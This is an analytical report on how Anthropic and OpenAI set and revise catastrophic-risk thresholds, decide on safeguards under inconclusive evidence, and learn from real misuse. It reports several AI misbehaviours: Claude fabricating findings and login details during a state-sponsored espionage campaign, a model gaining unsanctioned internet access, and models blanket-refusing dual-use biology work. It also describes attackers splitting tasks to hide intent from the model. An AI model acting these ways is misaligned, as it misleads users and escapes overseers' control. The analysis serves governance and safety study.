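Until May 2026, CB-2 covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors make novel weapons. Since 26 May, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier. To cross the new threshold, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do the whole job, from design to use, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. It has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from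 leading universities. The baseline is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

Two weeks after the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, but it still placed the model below CB-2. That would have been hard to defend under the old wording, because significantly uplifting such actors is much the same as significantly helping them.

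Anthropic writes in its version log that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good argument for the change, because a model could help a weapons programme significantly by saving it months of routine work, yet the programme would still fail if it lacked a key specialist. The new wording focuses on that bottleneck. It is also stricter in at least one respect. In February, Anthropic described the concern as weapons far more destructive than Covid-19, whereas the current threshold includes weapons with comparable consequences.

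The timing still raises the suspicion that Anthropic changed the threshold because Mythos 5 was about to cross it. Anthropic had revised its rules shortly before a major release once already. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, it narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to withstand, a revision it called minor. In 2024, it had also admitted finishing some evaluations three days after its own deadline, and then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse, but the episode also shows how easily a company can change a rule it finds inconvenient.

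Anthropic had little to gain in practice from keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2, since it introduced safeguards for both kinds of weapon anyway. But it may have wanted to avoid announcing that a model had crossed its higher threshold, because that would have drawn attention to the difference between what Anthropic planned to do and what it recommended for the whole industry.

The timing alone can't settle the matter, because an honest company may also notice a threshold's faults only when a model gets close to it. Dated drafts would be better evidence, because they could show whether Anthropic settled on the new wording before it had any test results for Mythos 5. If it did, those results can't have prompted the change. Anthropic could also publish its verdict under both wordings to show whether the change affected the outcome.

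The strongest evidence would be for Anthropic to commit, before testing its next model, to specific results that would count as replacing a specialist. The suspicion would weaken considerably if a model then produced those results and Anthropic accepted that it had crossed the threshold, but would grow if Anthropic rewrote the threshold again. So far, Anthropic has also used the new test for Mythos 5.1, but that model came out below the threshold too, so this does little to show what the company would do when a model crosses it.

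### Warning levels between the thresholds

The wording of CB-2 also makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold than above it. Testers need evidence about the whole job, which they can't ethically carry out, to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but they can conclude that it hasn't from a single stage at which it seems to fall short. Suppose a model can do all four stages of a project, and testers have an independent 80 per cent chance of demonstrating each one. They would demonstrate all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), so even testers acting in good faith would usually place a dangerous model below the threshold.

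One proposal would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add warning levels between them. Each level would be defined by something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help, or how much of the model's work experts have to correct. Some levels could cover knowledge and others practical work. The developer would decide in advance which safeguards each level required. Partial evidence would then be a reason to act, and a developer that chose not to act would have to explain why.

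In Anthropic's trials, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol. A developer could set thresholds on this measure, for example by promising to widen its filters if the average fell below 4 and to restrict the model to vetted users if it fell below 2.

The same trials also show a weakness of warning levels. With a warning level at 6 failures, Claude Opus 4.5 (5.6) would have triggered extra safeguards and the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6) would not, even though the difference may be due to chance. Larger trials would help, but they are slow and expensive. Warning levels would also rely on proxies for the danger, and they would give a developer more thresholds that it could later change.

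OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" on its automated tests. A model that passes them may have reached High or Critical capability, and OpenAI can then order a closer study. The company also begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. These measures give earlier warning, but passing an indicative threshold doesn't oblige OpenAI to add any particular safeguard.

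### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs further study. It then reviews the planned safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had a larger role in checking Anthropic's reasoning. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board.

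| Body | Role | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, and makes recommendations | No release |
| OpenAI's leadership | Accepts or rejects the recommendations, and decides how much residual risk to accept | Any release |
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Oversee the leadership and can demand reports | Any release, since the board can reverse the leadership's decisions |
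| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Made the final decision under the 2025 policy | Any release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives regular briefings, and can request outside reviews of risk reports | The choice of an outside reviewer |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Assess the company's risk reports | No release, although they can criticise its conclusions |

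OpenAI says its advisory group can't "filibuster", because the leadership can decide without it. The leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve for one year at a time, and its chair. The group still has some influence, because OpenAI documents its recommendations and employees can usually ask for a summary, so other people in the company can find out if an executive overrules it.

The advisory group has more authority over disclosure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that any employee can propose that OpenAI make a safety incident public, and that the group settles any disagreement. According to the same report, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The group may check these decisions.

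*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leaders want, and that objections from the advisory group or the board would probably fail. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that its leaders will sometimes accept delays for safety, but not what would happen if the leaders wanted to go ahead and another body objected.

Outside scrutiny is growing at both companies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. At Anthropic, the trust's power to approve reviewers makes it harder for the company to choose a friendly one. GovAI welcomes the greater openness of Anthropic's risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

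### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Developers that sign it define their own risk tiers, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and explain their reasoning to the regulator. They also publish a summary of their method if doing so is needed to reduce risk.

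California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A hack that caused more than $1 billion in damage might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal gang directed the model step by step.

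OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company responds to both sets of rules. For legal purposes, it sets the bar for harm at 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far lower than the bar in the company's own framework. But this has not produced a lower capability threshold for biological weapons, since the middle and top tiers use essentially the same wording as that framework's High and Critical thresholds.

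The law has had more effect on the list of risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025, but the European code requires developers to consider harmful manipulation, so the subject is back in the governance framework. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, sets no measurable tiers for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

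California doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators. The European code goes further and generally calls for independent experts to test a model, with exceptions such as when the developer has already shown that a similar model is safe or can't find a qualified evaluator. Testing a model is narrower than auditing whether the company kept its promises. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports.

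None of these three sets of rules specifies how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards, so the developer still sets that threshold. The law can make it harder to change the threshold quietly, because a company that materially changes its Californian framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. But that duty applies to the framework required by law, and Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy, so a change to CB-2 doesn't necessarily trigger it.

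Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety, and whether that case is good enough. OpenAI has proposed thresholds that all leading developers would share. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold, starting with evidence that it could monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

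Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to change the threshold for its own benefit, but they would need a measure suited to the danger. OpenAI suggests starting with a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and other tests. Perplexity may be a reasonable guide to general ability but is a poor guide to misuse. Two models with the same perplexity could give an attacker very different amounts of help, for example if one developer had removed dangerous biology from the training data.

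## Deciding when the evidence is inconclusive

Even with a well-worded threshold, a developer may finish its tests without knowing whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The long laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, which Anthropic had supported to get better evidence, didn't settle the question either.

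A developer with inconclusive evidence still has to choose, because releasing the model with ordinary safeguards is also a choice. Four decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and September 2026 show how they have made that choice.

### Claude Opus 4

In Anthropic's planning trial, the uplift from Claude Opus 4 was below the company's threshold but too close to rule out the danger. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two other reasons for concern. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before.

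Anthropic's policy required the stronger ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic couldn't determine that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and continued testing. It kept the ordinary safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less.

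The test results probably mattered less than this account suggests. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next frontier model the stronger safeguards, even if it hadn't established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready in time and expected to improve them through use, which is a benefit of acting early even if the model turns out to be harmless.

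### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks with many steps. The biological evidence that OpenAI published was mixed:

- On questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models.
- On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but worse than the median expert.
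- On ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, it got four right, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven specialists who each spent three to five hours with a version that didn't refuse thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They thought an inexperienced undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement.

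The literature questions are weaker evidence than they look, because SecureBio picked ones that o3 usually got wrong. Even without that bias, a model no better than o3 would get at least four of ten right about 5 per cent of the time, if the questions were equally hard. The specialists also expected the agent to be most useful to people with more training than the novices in OpenAI's High threshold. They did see a real threat from a resourceful and persistent novice, who would need that persistence because the agent's mistakes could set even a partly experienced person back by months.

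OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements could together push a model past it even if each looked minor. Boaz Barak of OpenAI defended the decision in Fortune (2025), saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections.

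The argument about small steps is a good one, because a developer that compares each model only with the one before could cross a threshold without ever seeing an alarming result. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted when it did. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of the release, points out that the new model performed much like o3, which OpenAI had released in April without rating it High. According to the critique, o3 had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI never explained why that didn't amount to meaningful uplift. The critique also says it is unclear which test results would have worried the company.

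### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI used a clearer rule for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an analysis of past cyberattacks that caused severe harm. Each attack required three skills: finding advanced flaws to exploit, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill and set a "canary" threshold on it as an early warning.

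These were rule-out tests, so a model that passed all three could still fall short of High. For example, none of the tests included a well-defended network with people watching for intruders. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and GPT-5.2-Codex had not been consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and treated the model as High.

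One of the three results was a narrow improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on the test of consistency, which uses flaws in web applications, and its predecessor scored 87. OpenAI ran each of 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. That could easily be luck, so this result alone is weak evidence that the new model was more consistent.

Among other measures, OpenAI sent risky-looking requests to an older, less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect only a very small share of traffic.

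### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI acted fastest on Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and consultation with experts, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI hadn't released Astra, so its first precautions were internal. It tightened the isolation of its test systems, paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard, and monitored every use of the model as an agent.

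OpenAI then spent 25 days gathering more evidence. By 1 September, experts had seen Astra turn unknown flaws in hardened software into working attacks, and OpenAI declared that the model had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company restricted the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

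OpenAI could settle the question quickly because its tests closely resembled the real task, and it could keep testing because it still had sole control of the model. Uncertainty about biological risks tends to last longer. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk the model posed.

### From proof of danger to proof of safety

A developer can wait to add safeguards until someone has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless someone has shown that the model isn't. Under either policy, a model that fails basic biology questions would get no safeguards, and one that has built a working attack on a well-defended system would get them. The policies differ when nobody can show whether the model is dangerous. All four decisions followed the second policy.

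Anthropic's shift happened largely without a change of rule. Its policy already required it to show that a model was safely below the threshold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet met that standard. But once models passed the quick tests, Anthropic needed slow and expensive trials to show the same thing. OpenAI described its decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as a "precautionary approach", and has since required more proof of safety in other parts of its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and that it requires stronger evidence that models behave as intended during training, even though this slows its releases.

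A developer needs to know how much doubt about a model's safety is enough to justify adding safeguards, which depends on the downsides of adding them. A rule that requires safeguards unless danger is ruled out would, taken literally, apply to every model, since no test can bring the probability of danger to zero. A rule that requires them only once danger is shown is just as unhelpful if it means waiting for certainty.

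### Finding the break-even probability

The usual rule for decisions of this kind is to add safeguards if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the model gives serious uplift, H is the harm that the safeguards would avoid if it does, and C is their cost. The break-even probability is C/H. Above it, the safeguards are worth having.

Suppose a model might give serious uplift and that, if it does, releasing it with only ordinary safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. (Righetti's estimates for AI help with laboratory work and planning imply a rise of about that size.) The expected harm in that case is $5 billion a year. Good filters would prevent 80 per cent of it, or $4 billion, and would cost $200 million a year, including the value of legitimate work they obstruct. The filters therefore break even if the probability that the model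 gives serious uplift is 5 per cent ($200 million divided by $4 billion).

The table compares good filters with two other options. The numbers are all invented.

| Option | Cost per year | Harm avoided per year if the danger is real | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good filters | $0.2 billion | $4 billion | 5% |
| Poor filters, which prevent 20 per cent of the harm | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | 20% |
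| Holding the model back for a year | $3 billion | $5 billion | 60% |

A developer that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of serious uplift should therefore add good filters but shouldn't withhold the model. Both decisions follow from the same rule, even though the first alone might suggest that the developer requires proof of safety, and the second that it requires proof of danger.

The 60 per cent figure compares holding the model back with doing nothing. If good filters are available, holding the model back avoids only $1 billion more harm than using them and costs $2.8 billion more, so it isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. If only poor filters are available, holding it back avoids an extra $4 billion of harm and is the better choice when the probability of danger is above 70 per cent. Anthropic therefore had a sensible kind of reason for pausing its releases in November,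 which was that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of harm. If serious uplift raised the yearly chance of catastrophe by only a tenth of a percentage point, the break-even probability for good filters would rise from 5 to 50 per cent. So two people who agree about the test results could still disagree about the safeguards. But the developer can decide without an exact value of p. If the break-even is 5 per cent and the experts' estimates range from 10 to 50 per cent, every estimate supports the same decision.

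It also matters whose losses the developer counts, because most victims of a pandemic would have no connection with the company. If it counted only 1 per cent of the $4 billion, it would weigh $40 million of avoided harm against $200 million of cost, and the filters would never seem worth adding. This gives outsiders a reason to want to see the calculation. Neither company gave a probability of serious uplift or a figure for the harm avoided when it announced its decisions, four in all.

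### When to wait for a better test

More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. Suppose the developer in the example initially puts the probability of serious uplift at 10 per cent and can run one of two trials.

The first is small. It would give a worrying result 60 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it were harmless. After a worrying result, the probability of danger would be 25 per cent. After a reassuring one, it would be

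(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 5.3 per cent.

Both figures are above the 5 per cent break-even, so the developer would keep the filters whatever the trial found. It should not pay for the trial unless it wants the result for another purpose.

The second trial is larger, and the corresponding rates are 80 and 10 per cent. A reassuring result would reduce the probability to 2.4 per cent, low enough for the developer to remove the filters. The developer would save about $17 million a month and accept about $8 million a month in expected harm, for a net gain of about $9 million a month.

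The value of that gain depends on how soon the result arrives. Suppose the developer will replace the model after a year. A three-month trial leaves nine months to benefit from a reassuring result. Since the chance of such a result is 83 per cent, the trial is worth about $64 million on average. A trial that takes a year or more, as the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models did, is worth nothing for this model, though it may help with decisions about later ones.

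The developer also has to decide what to do until the trial is finished. At a 10 per cent probability, a month without filters costs about $33 million in expected harm and saves $17 million, so the developer should add the filters first and run the trial with them in place. OpenAI did much the same with Astra, imposing stricter controls before it had finished testing. Waiting without filters makes sense only if the probability is already below the break-even point, and then the developer has little reason to wait.

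### Blocked research and false alarms

Critics of precaution object that it obstructs people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they might interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking.

In biology, the restrictions can be broader still. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic's latest models, such as Claude Fable 5, refuse dual-use biology requests entirely. Anthropic had described five cases of researchers using Claude for work on pathogens or toxins that might be misused, but did not claim that any of them meant to make a weapon. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* quotes the virologist Kristian Andersen, who told *Science* that many,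 if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. The users in all five cases had also tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions, which gave the company another reason for suspicion, but a scientist with an innocent project might do the same out of frustration.

Developers can reduce this cost by exempting people they have vetted. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its biology filters. Only a few hundred other people had one, not counting users of its government service. Vetting works well for a big company, but a small university laboratory may find it harder to pass. The developer also never sees the projects that people abandon or don't propose, so it will tend to underestimate C. If the filters in the example really cost $1 billion a year, the break-even probability would be 25 per cent, and a developer with a 10 per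 cent estimate should leave them off.

A second objection is that people stop taking repeated warnings seriously. The decision rule makes false alarms common even when the developer applies it perfectly. If a company adds safeguards to ten models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of giving serious uplift, it should expect nine of them to be harmless, and there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten are. Each decision may have been right, but the public will see a company that keeps warning of dangers that don't appear.

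Careless wording can hide the fact that evidence is inconclusive. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence (Fortune, 2026). Someone who read only Altman's statement would have thought that OpenAI had demonstrated the danger.

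The remedy is to state the doubt along with the decision, and to report later how it was resolved. OpenAI first said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and later said that it had. In biology, the later result came from a different model. OpenAI repeated in August 2025 that it lacked definitive evidence for GPT-5, and in 2026 it said that the test results of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, had met the High threshold. This suggests that OpenAI's warning was early rather than baseless, though it doesn't show that the earlier models were dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence.

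### Asking others to act on a doubt

A company may choose to be cautious itself, but it needs a stronger case to ask rivals or governments to share the burden. Anthropic found that being unsure whether its models had crossed a threshold was a weak argument for industry-wide action. Under the decision rule, a government that expected only a tenth of the increase in risk assumed in the example would have a break-even probability of 50 per cent, so evidence for a 10 per cent probability wouldn't persuade it.

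The difficulty is smaller for cheap measures. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced biology filters similar to its own, although nobody had proved that they were needed. A developer could also ask others to agree on the burden of proof rather than on the danger. For instance, companies could promise to add filters to any model that passes a shared set of quick tests, unless a good trial shows that the model doesn't need them. A company that doubts the danger could sign because it would expect trials to show that its models don't need filters. It would still have to pay for those trials, or for the filters until the results came in.

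### Why a filter needs less evidence than a halt

The strongest reply to most of these objections is that the safeguards have usually been much less disruptive than stopping work would have been. Anthropic expected its filters for Opus 4 to add only moderate computing costs, and aimed them at a narrow range of weapons-related requests. OpenAI's rerouting of risky requests left most users of GPT-5.3-Codex unaffected.

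Halts are much more disruptive. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). These halts had more to do with models acting on their own than with misuse, but a halt because of misuse would cause the same kind of disruption.

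Some safeguards use a lot of computing power, however. OpenAI estimated in August that its new internal monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitored. A developer should want better evidence before adopting a safeguard like that than it would need for a filter that affects a few requests in a thousand.

A filter is also easy to reverse. If it proves unnecessary, the developer can loosen it and users can resume their work, although they won't recover the time they lost. A developer that leaves out a necessary filter can't undo what attackers learned without it. The developer can therefore start with the cautious option and relax it later with little harm. A halt to training is harder to reverse, because the company can restart but can't recover the lost weeks, and a rival may have used them to get ahead.

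### When a safeguard can come off

A filter is reversible in practice only if some evidence would persuade the developer to remove it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the ordinary safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. But in February 2026 it still required ASL-3 for every model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserved its uplift trials for weaker ones. This is a reasonable use of scarce trials, but it means the strongest models keep their safeguards by default. OpenAI has also continued to treat successive models as High in biology.

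The rule still exempts some models from the stricter safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 is newer than Opus 4, but in February 2026 it was under the ordinary safeguards because Anthropic considered it less capable. If models keep improving, it may also be right to keep the stricter safeguards on the strongest ones.

In principle, the developer should add a safeguard when p × H rises above C and remove it when p × H falls below C. Four kinds of evidence could justify removing one.

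The most direct evidence for removing safeguards would be a trial showing that the model gives attackers little help. The trial would have to be large enough to detect the uplift that matters, and its participants would have to resemble the attackers in the threat model and use the model without its filters. Slow trials are more useful for this decision than they are before a release. If a strong model gives little help, weaker ones probably do too, so one trial could justify removing safeguards from several older models.

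The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models shows how hard it would be to meet this standard. The upper end of its 95 per cent range was a 2.62-fold increase in novices' success rate. This is not directly comparable with the 2.8-fold threshold that Anthropic used for Opus 4, which applied to scores on a written plan rather than completed laboratory work. A developer that wanted to remove its filters therefore could not claim that the trial had cleared models of that generation just because 2.62 is slightly below 2.8. The result is a reason to lower p, but it is not enough to show that attackers would gain little.

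Evidence about the rest of the world could also reduce H. If DNA suppliers checked every order reliably, or software companies had fixed most of the flaws that a model can find, an attacker would achieve less with the model's help. The spread of equally capable open-weight models also reduces H. But a developer should be more cautious about relying on that argument, because every competitor could use it too.

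Sometimes the problem is the safeguard itself. By February 2026, Anthropic had put less emphasis on offline monitoring, in which software reviews conversations after they take place, because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough to prioritize". A developer can reach that conclusion without knowing whether the model is dangerous, because H is close to zero if the safeguard prevents almost no harm.

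Finally, a less disruptive safeguard may work as well. OpenAI plans to keep adjusting Astra's protections to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and to widen access for defenders through its Daybreak programme. Loosening safeguards in stages lets the developer watch for misuse among a small group before extending access. This approach works better against hackers, who often leave traces quickly, than against someone planning a biological attack. Months without visible misuse would be little evidence that the biological risk is low, because very few people attempt such an attack even when nothing stops them.

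A developer can make the removal of a safeguard more credible by setting the conditions for removal when it adds the safeguard. In the example, it could promise to review the filters after six months and remove them if a trial of a specified size put the probability of serious uplift below 5 per cent. This would make it harder for the developer to drop the filters merely because they were driving customers away, or to keep them out of habit after the evidence had changed.

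## What real misuse shows

Tests and trials rely on people playing the attacker. Once a model is in use, its developer can also watch what real attackers try to do with it, if the model runs on the developer's own servers. A few developers employ threat intelligence teams to do this and publish some of what they find.

### How developers look for misuse

An investigation often begins with a filter. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Staff then investigated the user, partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), explains that investigators also look for irregular patterns across accounts and try to trace them to one organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little.

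A single request may not reveal misuse. Anthropic banned a user who was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers and who asked for little more than price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Only the whole series of requests showed what the user was doing. Investigators can't always see the whole series, since some services that offer Claude keep no record of conversations.

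The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. For each case, Anthropic describes who the attacker seems to be, what they did and what Claude contributed. For some of the cyberattacks, it also lists indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that let other defenders recognise the same attacker.

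Other developers have reported some of the same problems. OpenAI has warned about distillation since early 2025, and Google published a report on it in 2026. But Anthropic believes that no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons, so there are no earlier cases from other companies to compare with its own.

A case of misuse is most useful when it contradicts the threat model. If it involves a kind of attacker that analysts left out, they should add that attacker and ask how many more there might be. If attackers get through a stage that was supposed to stop them, analysts should raise their estimate of the chance of success at that stage and look for the new bottleneck. If attackers keep failing at a stage that looked easy, an AI model that helps with the other stages matters less than analysts thought.

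### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the attackers GTG-1002 and describes them as a well-resourced group sponsored by the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company has "high confidence" in that attribution. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman replied that China does not support hacking.

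The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

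The labour saved is the important consequence for a threat model. If people used to do all the work and now do 10 to 20 per cent of it, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations, assuming that staff time was the only limit. However, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check its claims, an obstacle that few threat models would have listed. If checking raised the human share from 10 to 20 per cent, it would halve the number of operations the team could run.

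The case is much less informative about uplift. The group was already skilled and well funded, and most of its tools were standard ones that anyone can download. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without Claude.

### Doubts about the account

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it "a marketing stunt" and reports Kevin Beaumont's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refuses to believe that attackers can get models to do things that nobody else can. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,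 told an alarmed American senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him.

The missing indicators are the most serious problem. Without them, other companies couldn't search their own records for the same attackers, and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent rests on Anthropic's reading of logs that only it can see. A commercial motive to exaggerate makes outside checks more important, although it doesn't show that the account is false.

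The attackers hid their purpose, and Anthropic says that each task looked legitimate by itself, which partly answers Tentler's objection. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* also cites, as a reason for doubt, researchers' finding that AI agents couldn't carry out tasks with many steps without human input. That argument is weaker now, because Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated 32-step attack by itself five months later. But Mythos Preview was a newer and stronger model, so its success can't confirm what an older one did in 2025.

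### More attackers, with fewer people

The cyber cases in the September 2026 report are better documented. Anthropic published indicators for several of them, and Microsoft had already described one of the techniques in July, so outsiders have some independent confirmation. The table shows how five of the cases might change a threat model.

| Attacker | What happened | Possible change to the threat model |
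|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, and used AI to rebuild its malicious software when security products detected it | Detection delays a capable attacker for less time |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations, and found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month | The search for new flaws needs fewer experts |
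| Affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work | One success can do damage to hundreds of victims |
| One French-speaking political activist | Broke into at least four websites, and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform | A lone actor can run a campaign against many targets |
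| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days but never reached the unreleased Claude model it was after | Attackers will look for restricted models through other companies |

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist is good evidence for this, but the undergraduates are weaker evidence than they seem, because one had already interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Listing that person only as a "student" in a threat model would understate their skill and overstate what AI contributed. Anthropic also says that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is a judgement by the company's investigators, who had no comparison group.

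One fraud operation depended on a step that AI could not do. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on dating apps and talk to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio still had to hire real people for live video calls, because users wanted proof that the profiles were genuine. An analyst who looked only at the quality of Claude's messages would have missed that cost. It will probably shrink as AI-generated video improves.

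All these attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, except in one distillation case. Anthropic credits the stronger models' safeguards for this, at least for cyberattacks, but the Mythos models are also not available to the general public, so fewer attackers could try them.

### Biologists who hid where they were

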